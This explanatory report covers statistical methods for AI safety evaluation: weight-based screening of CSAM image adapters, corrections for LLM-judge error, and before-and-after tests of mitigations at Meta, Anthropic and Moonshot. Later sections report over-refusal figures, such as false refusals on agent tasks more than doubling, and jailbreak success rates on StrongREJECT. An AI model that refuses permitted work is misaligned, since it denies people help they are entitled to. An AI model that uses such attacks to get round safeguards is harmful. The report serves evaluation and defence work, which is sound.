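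In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute screen adapters without running the model. They examine the adapter's weights, the stored numbers that make up its changes to the model. For each layer, they calculate the direction in which the adapter pushes the model most strongly. They then join these directions into one list and train a simple classifier on it. Because the model never runs, the method produces no half-finished image whose legality could be disputed. The calculation also needs no specialised hardware.

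Without using any illegal material, the team trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces that looked like children, youths or adults, and tested whether the classifier could tell the three groups apart. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. The classifier's score for "child" also rose steadily with the share of children's faces in an adapter's training images. On a wider test with seven kinds of subject, such as birds, textures and faces, Gaussian probing did slightly better, at 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two methods raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something the other misses.

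Africa and colleagues then applied the age classifier to 627 adapters unrelated to people's ages, and it made no confident misclassifications. That is encouraging for a platform where most uploads are harmless. But the test doesn't cover lawful adapters for drawing children in picture books or family portraits. These are the lawful adapters most likely to be wrongly flagged, because a classifier trained only on age would be expected to flag them.

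Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the relevant material, but they had few examples and can't let others examine them. Africa and colleagues used a large set of adapters built from open datasets, but none combined children with sexual content. Their result is therefore evidence that age can be detected from an adapter, not that the method detects CSAM. An authorised body that holds the illegal adapters could run both methods on them and publish the error rates.

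Platforms have reason to want even imperfect tools of this kind, because adapter descriptions are unreliable. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 adapters on one hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21% of them. Uploaders can also write misleading descriptions. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that detection without images would spare investigators from generating abusive material to establish what a model was made for.

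### What companies publish, and what they keep secret

Anthropic gives separate child safety rates for single messages and conversations, with margins of error and a description of the mistakes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a score for sexual content involving minors on its deliberately difficult prompts. Meta's April report on Muse Spark gives no rates, and its worked examples cover self-harm and violent crime rather than child safety. The report states that child safety met the launch requirement, but not what the requirement was or how close the model came to failing it.

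The published figures can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's models scored lower than Anthropic's on single messages, but OpenAI had selected difficult cases. The same Anthropic models scored from 84% to 89% on conversations, which shows how much the choice of test affects the score.

Researchers have good reasons to keep much of this material private. Offenders could learn what to ask from a list of requests that a model answered, and publishing the names or locations of abusive adapters would help people find them. Africa and colleagues tested two moderately effective ways of evading their detector and withheld the details. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask other researchers to report weaknesses in their tool privately, so that they can fix it before anyone describes the problem in public.

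But secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how serious a failure was. In the 16% of conversations where Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately, it may almost always have given too much detail to someone claiming to be a teacher, as the experts' summary suggests, or it may have given a few much worse answers. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic counted as inappropriate or how the failures were spread across languages and types of request. They have even less to examine in Meta's case.

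Companies could disclose more about their child safety tests without releasing any prompts. They could report how many conversations they ran, how many failures occurred at each level of severity, and how often automated graders agreed with trained people. They could also ask an independent body to confirm the details of prompts and transcripts they keep private, as STREAM allows for chemical and biological tests. In many countries, existing law would let a child protection charity do this for text, but for images it would need the kind of authorisation that the UK is preparing.

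## Combining automated scores with human-checked samples

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have software grade everything and people grade a sample. They then use the human labels to estimate the software's error, a step called calibration. Meta, for example, calibrates the LLM judges in its content safety tests against human labels.

Calibration can change either the judge or the result. Evaluators can rewrite the judge's instructions, or move its threshold, until its verdicts match people's more closely. They can also leave the judge unchanged, measure its sensitivity and specificity, and use them to correct the violation rate. Tuning the judge and measuring its errors require separate sets of labels, because a judge tuned on 500 labelled answers will probably do better on those 500 than on new ones, so reusing them would make its error rates look too low.

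### Correcting the rate for grader error

The answers that a grader flags are a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

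Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 200 of 10,000 answers, or 2%. The estimated true rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.27%, which is about 127 violations. The judge would catch about 101 of these and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,873 answers, for a total of 200 flags.

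The result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate (2% flagged, sensitivity 0.80) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.50% |
| 0.995 | 1.89% |
| 0.99 | 1.27% |
| 0.98 | 0% |
| 0.97 | −1.30% |

At a specificity of 0.98, false alarms alone would account for all 200 flags. A rate can't be negative, so a negative estimate means either that the measured specificity is too low for this set of answers or that chance produced unusually few flags. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 0.99, raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 only lowers the estimate from 1.45% to 1.12%.

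The uncorrected rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and too low above that point, which is 4.8% for the judge in the example. If one model breaks the policy on 1.27% of answers and another on 10%, the judge flags 2% and 8.9%. The second model breaks the policy about eight times as often as the first, but the judge flags it only about four and a half times as often.

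### How many human labels the correction needs

Evaluators have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both these estimates and the test answers. Suppose the error rates in the example came from 100 violations, of which the judge caught 80, and 500 acceptable answers, of which it wrongly flagged five. Their method then gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 2.3%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so grading another 10,000 answers with the same judge would barely narrow the interval.

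Lee, Zeng and colleagues also propose a way to divide the human labelling. People first label a small pilot set, such as ten answers of each kind, and the evaluator then collects more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. In this example, their variance formula leads to labelling about 19 acceptable answers for every violation, even though the test is designed to find violations, because a small error in specificity affects thousands of answers.

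For rare violations, the correction may be no better than human grading alone. If people read 600 randomly chosen answers and found eight violations, the interval for the violation rate would be about 0.6% to 2.6%, slightly narrower than the one from 600 calibration labels and 10,000 automated grades. The correction's main advantage is that an evaluator may be able to reuse the calibration labels for later models.

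That reuse is risky because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, it assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers. Suppose an evaluator measures a specificity of 0.99 on one model and applies it to another whose odd style lowers it to 0.98. If the second model never breaks the policy, the judge will flag 2% of its answers, and the corrected violation rate will be 1.27%.

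A calibration set that works for common outcomes can be useless for rare ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, GPT-5.4 judged whether points made by different reviewers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 others, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers used these figures to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. If a safety judge with the same error rates flagged 2% of answers, the same correction would give an impossible violation rate of −1.4%.

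The peer review study also shows how to calculate an interval when the items are not independent. Pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so the researchers repeatedly drew whole papers at random, rather than single pairs, and recalculated the result 10,000 times. Each time, they also varied the judge's error rates within the range consistent with the 164 labels. A safety evaluator who sends each request in five wordings should draw whole requests in the same way, because 5,000 answers to 1,000 requests contain less information than answers to 5,000 different requests.

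The correction becomes unreliable when the judge performs little better than chance. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

The formula is also little help if the judge flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitored AI agents handling transactions. If the specificity is 1, the formula then gives zero whether the judge catches 90% of failures or 10%. The study concludes that a flagged rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate without human data. If human data are used to estimate the judge's sensitivity, a limit can be calculated. For a judge that flags none of 1,000 answers, the limit on the true rate is almost 2% at a sensitivity of 0.20 and less than 0.5% at 0.80.

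A judge's sensitivity has to be measured on the same unit as the rate it is used to correct. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge's sensitivity of about 0.2 is the share of failure patterns it caught, while the flagged rate counts individual turns in a conversation. The study therefore offers only a rough illustration when it estimates that judges undercount failures by a factor of three to six. For the same reason, a judge's error rates on single messages can't correct a violation rate for whole conversations, such as those in Anthropic's child safety test.

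### Reading a sample of the answers that passed

Evaluators can avoid estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity by using a form of two-stage sampling. The judge first sorts all the answers into flagged and unflagged. People then read every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

In the same set of 10,000 answers, people read all 200 flagged answers and confirm 100 violations. They then read 500 of the 9,800 unflagged answers and find one more. At that rate, the unflagged answers contain about 20 violations, so the estimated total is about 120, or 1.2%.

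The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the unflagged answers. People found one violation in a sample of 500, so at 95% confidence all 9,800 could contain between 1 and about 109. The total could therefore be between 101 and 209, and the judge's sensitivity between 48% and 99%. Even if people had found no violations in the sample, the judge could have missed about 70.

Reading only the flagged answers would show an evaluator that half the flags were correct, but not how many violations the judge missed. If people read 2,000 unflagged answers and found four violations, the estimate would still be about 20 missed violations, but the range would narrow to between 5 and 50. At three minutes per answer, this would take one reader 100 hours.

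For the same amount of human reading, two-stage sampling also gives a narrower range than a simple random sample, mainly by raising the lower limit. If people read 700 answers chosen at random from all 10,000 and found eight violations, the total number of violations could be between about 50 and 225. Reading 200 flagged and 500 unflagged answers instead raises the lower limit to 101 but reduces the upper limit only to 209.

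Human mistakes can also distort the estimate, because each violation in the unflagged sample counts as about 20 in the total. If a reader wrongly marks 0.5% of acceptable answers as violations, the 500 unflagged answers will produce two or three false violations on average, which would add about 50 to the total. A second person should therefore check every violation the first reader finds in that sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also treat the human label as the truth in their correction, once people have settled any disagreement.

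OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows where such a sample would help. OpenAI used deliberately difficult prompts to generate 3,112 images in the model's standard mode. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, marked 685 of them as violations. OpenAI's text and image filters caught 658 of these (96.1%).

Ten judgements reduce random variation, but the grader may make the same mistake every time. The card reports no human check of the 2,427 images that the grader passed. If 2% of them were violations that the filters had also missed, the filters' true detection rate would be about 90%.

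### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with a human estimate and uses the automated grades to make it more precise. People label a random sample of the test answers, and the judge grades both the sample and the full set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula for PPI++, a refined version:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

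The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain more or fewer flagged answers than usual. The weight λ determines how much that term changes the human estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, while PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the estimate's variance.

Suppose people read 500 of the 10,000 answers, chosen at random, and find six violations, or 1.2%. The judge flagged 12 of those 500, or 2.4%, but only 2% of the full set. The sample therefore contained a slightly higher share of suspicious answers than the full set, so the 1.2% estimate should come down. It falls to 0.8% with λ at 1, and to about 1.0% with λ at about 0.4, the best value in this example.

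For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, at a true rate of 1.27%, PPI++ would still need a human sample, but it would make 500 human labels about as informative as 800. If λ, the weight given to the automated grades, were fixed at 1, the grades would add almost nothing, because the judge's false alarms would introduce about as much variation as its correct flags remove.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method, the efficient influence function estimator. The evaluator uses the human sample to estimate how often flagged and unflagged answers are violations, then applies both rates to the full set. If people confirmed five of the 12 flagged answers in the sample and found one violation among the 488 others, the estimate would be 200 × 5/12 plus 9,800 × 1/488, or about 103 violations. The formula also adds the average remaining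 error in the human sample, which is zero in this case. The result is 1.0%, the same as with PPI++. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the two methods become equivalent for large samples when there are only two possible verdicts.

Both methods require the human-checked sample to resemble the test. Suppose an evaluator instead takes the human labels from a set of attack prompts on which 30% of answers are violations. The judge would flag 24.7% of those answers, compared with 2% of the test answers. With λ at 1, prediction-powered inference would estimate a violation rate of 2% + (30% − 24.7%) = 7.3%, although the true rate is 1.27%.

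The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 1.27% here, which is why Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it when the calibration and test sets differ. But it does so only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and attack prompts often change both. An evaluator who can collect new labels for each model has good reason to use prediction-powered inference or two-stage sampling, since neither depends on how the judge behaved on an earlier model.

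### Rare abuse in live traffic

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as violations become rarer, so the same classifier can look excellent on a prepared test set and poor on real traffic. Suppose an image classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and checks a million images:

| Share of images that are abusive | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
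| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Few developers of CSAM classifiers have published enough to show this effect. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new CSAM image classifier, with separate sections for offline evaluation (on prepared images) and online evaluation. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision can differ greatly between prepared images and real traffic. ROOST, which makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, calls the card the first for a CSAM classifier.

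OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flags were therefore about twice as likely to be correct, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by about 1.9.

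That means reviewers look at about half as many images to find the same number of cases. But a relative improvement doesn't show how high the precision is, since it could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. It also doesn't show the sensitivity, because both tools could be missing the same images.

OpenAI's early partners measured different things, so their results can't be ranked. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but the share of correct flags could be higher or lower, depending on the company's rules for banning users. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children,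 which is its sensitivity for that kind of material.

Sensitivity also varied between groups of children. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in OpenAI's model card (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). ROOST adds that performance was weaker for the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video.

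A correction that uses one average sensitivity would hide part of this gap. Suppose a platform has 1,000 abusive images of Black children and the classifier finds 613. Dividing by a sensitivity of 85% would give an estimate of 721, which is still 279 too low, and reviewers wouldn't see the images the classifier missed. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the difference and expect similar gaps in other classifiers, whose developers publish no such figures. They caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so they may not identify the cause of the gap.

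A random sample of live traffic would seldom contain abuse that the classifier missed, so evaluators have to estimate sensitivity from prepared sets of known cases, which may not resemble new abuse. They estimate precision from live traffic, and reviewers can do this as part of their normal work, because OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

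### Which cases people should read

When people can't read everything, developers send them the cases where human judgement seems most valuable. Developers usually choose these cases by severity, the grader's uncertainty, or disagreement between graders.

Severity matters most for weapons, where a single answer can change a decision about safeguards. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert checked the results and found a limited number accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI therefore set its safeguards as if the model had high biological capability. An average violation rate could not have supported that decision, because it gives a vague answer the same weight as a workable one.

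Software can use classifier scores to select uncertain cases or likely violations for human review. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, suggests using the scores for each category to fill review queues. It warns that a refusal can still trigger a flag, so the queue may include safe answers to alarming requests. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, Google's Content Safety API assigns images and videos a review priority, which is higher for material that is more likely to be abusive. Reviewers find the most violations by reading the highest-scoring cases first, but cases near the threshold are more useful for deciding where to set it.

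Disagreement between judges can identify unclear cases, but it can also fill the human review queue with cases where the judges apply different policies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used six judges to sort English requests for regulated advice into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Llama 3.3 labelled 81% of them safe and Gemma 3 only 13%. If people reviewed every disagreement, they would have to read at least two-thirds of the requests because of those two judges alone. Clarifying what "dual-use" means first would take less work. Since judges often share mistakes, people also need to read some of the answers on which all of them agree.

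A sample chosen in any of these ways is deliberately unrepresentative, so its average is not the violation rate. To estimate the rate, the evaluator has to know each answer's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. If people read half of a group, each violation they find counts as two. Suppose an evaluator divides the 10,000 answers into three groups:

| Group | Answers | Read by people | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
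|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Passed, but judges disagreed | 800 | 400 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Passed, and judges agreed | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

People read 900 answers and found 105 violations, or 11.7%. The weighted estimate is 110 violations in 10,000 answers, or 1.1%. This estimate is uncertain because the last group could contain up to about 110 violations, even though a sample of 300 answers from it had none.

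Weighting can't correct for a group of items that nobody reviews. OpenAI states that its internal experts review possible child abuse only when a classifier has flagged it. This limits reviewers' exposure and protects users' privacy, but it also means that the review can't find what the classifiers miss. Because every item in such a sample has been flagged, whether or not it is a violation, the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 100% and its specificity 0%. With these figures, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction is zero, so the correction can't produce an estimate.

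The reviewed cases can also become unrepresentative if reviewers start with the highest priority and run out of time. The unread cases are then the ones the software rated least serious, so treating them as missing at random would overstate the violation rate. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing a small random sample before sorting the queue and making sure reviewers finish that sample. Mixing the sampled answers with the flagged ones and hiding the scores also keeps reviewers from assuming that every answer is a violation.

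## Comparing results before and after a mitigation

A mitigation is a measure meant to reduce harmful output or its consequences, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, adding a filter, or changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives in a product). To find out whether a mitigation worked, evaluators compare results with and without it. Their conclusion depends on how they define "worked" and on whether anything else changed between the two tests.

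### What "worked" can mean

The goal of a mitigation is usually to make the model break the policy less often. A developer that removes dangerous material from the training data instead wants the model to be less capable, so that any answer it gives is of little use to an attacker. A developer may also set a limit in advance and check whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after the mitigation, is below it. A model that refused everything could meet most of these goals, so a fair test also needs a limit on the rise in false refusals.

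A mitigation can lower a model's violation rate without lowering it enough for release. If the rate falls from 6% to 2.4%, a developer that had set a limit of 1% still shouldn't release the model.

Two models can also receive the same risk rating for different reasons. In April, Meta rated the cyber risk of the first Muse Spark as moderate solely because the model's capabilities were limited. In July, Meta could no longer rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was "high risk" without safeguards, so its rating of "moderate or lower" depended on them. Only the July rating would therefore be invalid if the safeguards failed.

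### What to fix in advance

Before the comparison, evaluators should write down the threshold, the prompts, the grader and the model configuration. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its model meets. Changing the prompts, grader or configuration can also change the score, and readers then can't separate that effect from the mitigation's. As with any holdout set, the people who build the mitigation shouldn't have access to the test prompts.

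In Anthropic's child safety conversations, for example, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5 when neither had a system prompt, and slightly better when both had the Claude.ai system prompt. Both differences could be due to chance, but a developer that chose the configuration after seeing the results could report whichever one it preferred.

### One model with two scores

A change of grader can have a much larger effect. StrongREJECT v2, the general test on which Meta reported two different scores for the first Muse Spark, contains 202 forbidden behaviours. Meta took 161 from a public benchmark and added 41 written with experienced red teamers. The scores correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

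| Model | April report | July report |
|---|---|---|
| First Muse Spark | 44.6% (90 of 202) | 25.2% (51 of 202) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% (165 of 202) | 51.0% (103 of 202) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 0.5% (1 of 202) |

In April, an LLM judge scored each answer for harmfulness. People at Meta read the highest-scoring answers and found that up to 30% were false alarms, including some that didn't answer the question. Meta therefore added a second judge, which checked these answers against a weighted rubric for each request. An attack counted as successful only if it also scored at least 0.8 on the rubric, a cut-off Meta chose after looking at how the scores were distributed.

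By July, Meta had revised the judges again to remove more false alarms, and it attributes the lower scores to this change. If the new judges are right, more than two-fifths of the successes reported in April were not successes. But the new judges may instead miss real successes, and Meta's footnote explaining the change reports no human labels that would show which is true. The attacks may also have changed slightly, because Meta's July description leaves out a stage of public attack templates that it listed in April.

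When the July judges grade both models, the score falls by 25 percentage points from the first Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1. This is a very large improvement, from 51 successful attacks to one. Comparing the first model's April score with Muse Spark 1.1's July score gives a fall of 44 points, but 44% of that fall came from the change in grading.

Even without the footnote, readers could have spotted the problem from Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, which fell by 31 points although Meta's mitigations couldn't have affected Google's model. Evaluators can include an unchanged model in both rounds as a control. An open-weight model works best, because a company can update a model behind an API without telling its users. Evaluators should also save the original answers so that they can regrade both sets whenever they change the judge.

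### A paired test

When the prompts stay the same, evaluators can compare the two answers to each prompt, which tells them more than comparing the totals. Suppose a model breaks the policy on 30 of 500 prompts before a mitigation and on 12 afterwards:

| | After: violation | After: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: violation | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Before: acceptable | 6 | 464 | 470 |
| Total | 12 | 488 | 500 |

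The mitigation fixed 24 failures, but six prompts that had produced safe responses now produce violations. The other 470 prompts had the same result both times, so they provide no evidence about whether the mitigation made the model more or less safe.

McNemar's test uses only the 30 prompts whose results changed. If the mitigation had no effect, each of these would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. The chance of six or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 768,212/2³⁰, or about 0.0007. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives *p* ≈ 0.0014, so chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven. The violation rate fell by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 5.7.

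The same totals can produce different *p*-values. If the mitigation had fixed 18 failures and caused none, *p* would be below 0.00001. If it had fixed all 30 and caused 12 new ones, *p* would be about 0.008. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an evaluator publishes only "30 before, 12 after".

People need to read the six new failures, because some may not be real. A grader with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag about five of 470 acceptable answers, so false alarms could explain most of the six. Some results may also have changed because the model's answers vary from run to run. Evaluators can measure this variation by running the unmitigated model twice and counting the prompts whose results change.

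If the new failures are real, their content matters more than their number. McNemar's test gives every violation the same weight. The 24 fixed answers might have been vague remarks about explosives, while one of the six new failures contains a workable procedure for a chemical weapon. The product would then be more dangerous despite the low *p*-value. The new failures may also share a cause. For example, if all six are in Hindi, the developer may have trained the model only on English refusals.

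Readers should check some of the 24 fixed answers too, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. An answer may have passed the second time only because the model added an apology before giving the same forbidden detail.

### When a test finds no violations

After a successful mitigation, a test may find no violations at all, but the true rate can still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

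(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three says that if n trials produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no violations in 300 trials, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no violations, or about 47,000 with one.

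In July, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 gave no forbidden answers to 80 plain requests for cyber misuse or to a more severe set of 254. By the rule of three, the rate of forbidden answers to similar requests could still be as high as nearly 4% for the first set and 1.2% for the second.

Running 300 prompts 100 times each doesn't give 30,000 independent trials, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and it assumes the grader would have recognised every violation. Even a proven rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, since a million dangerous requests would produce about 100 forbidden answers.

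### System prompts that help or harm

Anthropic's child safety results isolate the effect of the Claude.ai system prompt fairly well, because the same model ran with and without it. If Fable 5.1 took part in about 140 conversations in each configuration, as the margin of error suggests, the system prompt reduced its failures from about 22 to none. A difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The conversations weren't identical, however, because the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so evaluators can pair the scenarios but not the individual messages.

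The system prompt protects only people who use Claude.ai. A developer who builds a service on the API without similar instructions gets the model without this protection, which failed in one conversation in six. The prompt led the model to refuse very few legitimate single messages, but it might cause more false refusals in long, legitimate conversations with a teacher or a social worker.

At Meta, a system prompt made a chatbot easier to attack. Before the launch of the first Muse Spark, attacks on the deployed chatbot's thinking mode succeeded for 63% of the behaviours in StrongREJECT v2, compared with 44.6% for the bare model, even though the chatbot had extra filters. Meta traced most of the gap to the system prompt, which made the model more willing to follow detailed product requests and in places seemed to conflict with the safety rules the model had learned in training.

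After Meta rewrote the prompt, the rate fell to 52%, but the product was still easier to attack than the bare model. The improvement may be smaller on new requests, since Meta measured the fix on the same test that had revealed the problem.

Results can differ between modes of one product. Meta sent 600 direct requests for cyber misuse to three configurations of the first Muse Spark. The bare model gave forbidden help in 1.5% of cases, the chatbot's instant mode in 0.2% and its thinking mode in 2.2%. A developer that tested only the instant mode would have concluded that the product's safeguards prevented most of the forbidden help.

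### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit both what its model could do and what it would answer. Limiting what an open-weight model can do matters because people who download it can train it to stop refusing. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after initial training on a large body of text.

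*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in two stages of training. It removed this material for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect using an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model had three attempts to turn a flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores on the test of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash.

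The version trained without the removal is the right baseline for judging the mitigation, but developers seldom publish one. The released model scored 9.5 percentage points lower than that version and more than twice as high as Kimi K3. Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability, but people who download K3.1 Pro still get a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor.

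The measured loss may also be due to chance. All four scores exactly match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data removal, and McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of at least 0.5. A test of 42 or 63 tasks would fit the scores equally well. With 63, the difference could be statistically significant, but only if the model solved no task after the removal that it had failed before.

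On the other hand, allowing three attempts can make a real effect look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. The mitigation would hinder an attacker who can keep trying less than one with only one attempt.

Whether the removal was enough depends on the standard. Constantin reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The DeepSeek score supports the view that it succeeded, though on a 21-task test the two models would differ by a single task. This standard is relative, so the permitted level of danger rises whenever another company releases a stronger open model. Meeting it doesn't establish that a model that solves 81% of such tasks is safe to release.

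Removing training data can also remove useful skills, a problem comparable to false refusals. This matters here because, as Maier notes, Moonshot defends open release partly by arguing that it helps defenders. Comparing both versions' scores on ordinary coding and defensive work would show how much the mitigation reduced the model's usefulness to defenders.

### From "high risk" to "moderate or lower"

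For chemistry and biology, Meta rated the first Muse Spark "high risk" without mitigations and "moderate or lower" with them. Meta based the "high risk" rating on capability tests of the helpful-only version, including tests of the hard steps in weapons development. The published evidence for the lower rating is mainly the deployed chatbot's refusal rates. Besides its high refusal rates on BioTIER and the virology questions, the chatbot refused 99.4% of prompts about chemical weapons and 94.3% of 87 questions about dangerous pathogens.

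These results support the conclusion that the chatbot refuses most dangerous requests, but they aren't a before-and-after comparison, because one set of tests measures what the model can do and the other measures what it declines to do. A direct comparison would send the hard-step tasks to the deployed chatbot and count how many still got enabling answers. Refusal rates can't show this. The chatbot refused 94.3% of the 87 pathogen questions, but the five it didn't refuse may have been the least dangerous or the most dangerous.

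Meta also publishes no number for its "high risk" threshold or for the refusals it requires under each attack template, so outsiders can't tell what refusal rate would have kept the model in the higher category.

Meta also relies on measures to deter persistent misuse and on monitoring users' behaviour over time. It doesn't describe all its safeguards because the details could help people get around them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means readers can check only the refusal layer, even though the rating covers the whole system.

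The lack of a numerical limit made the July results harder to interpret. Meta concluded that its safeguards still performed robustly with Muse Spark 1.1. The BioTIER refusal rate in English was almost the same as in April, but across other languages it fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. The share of prompts in those languages that the system didn't refuse therefore nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.0%. The system would have passed under a preset limit of 5% for that share but failed under a limit of 3%. The new model may not have caused the increase, because the configuration had also changed, from the chatbot to the system that serves outside developers.

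### False refusals beside every gain

A lower violation rate is less impressive if the model achieved it by refusing more of everything. Meta's two reports contain enough results to check this for the change from the first Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1, both without outside filters:

| Requests | Harmful results | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General (StrongREJECT v2 for harm, OR-Bench for false refusals) | 25.2% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 4.8% |
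| Weapons, terrorism and crime (FORTRESS) | Risk score 20.2 → 12.3 | 6.7% → 6.2% |
| Cyber tasks with software tools | 2.4% → 0.7% | 4.3% → 4.7% |
| Malicious tasks with software tools (AgentHarm) | 26.0% → 3.4% | 6.8% → 16.5% |

On general requests, the new model gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless ones, so it must have become better at telling them apart. But on AgentHarm, false refusals more than doubled. Meta had removed some tasks from AgentHarm between the reports, but this probably explains little of the rise, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's false refusal rate was 6.9% on the old version and 5.7% on the new one. In July, Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1's AgentHarm results only with those of other companies' models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused even more harmless tasks, which made the new model look helpful.

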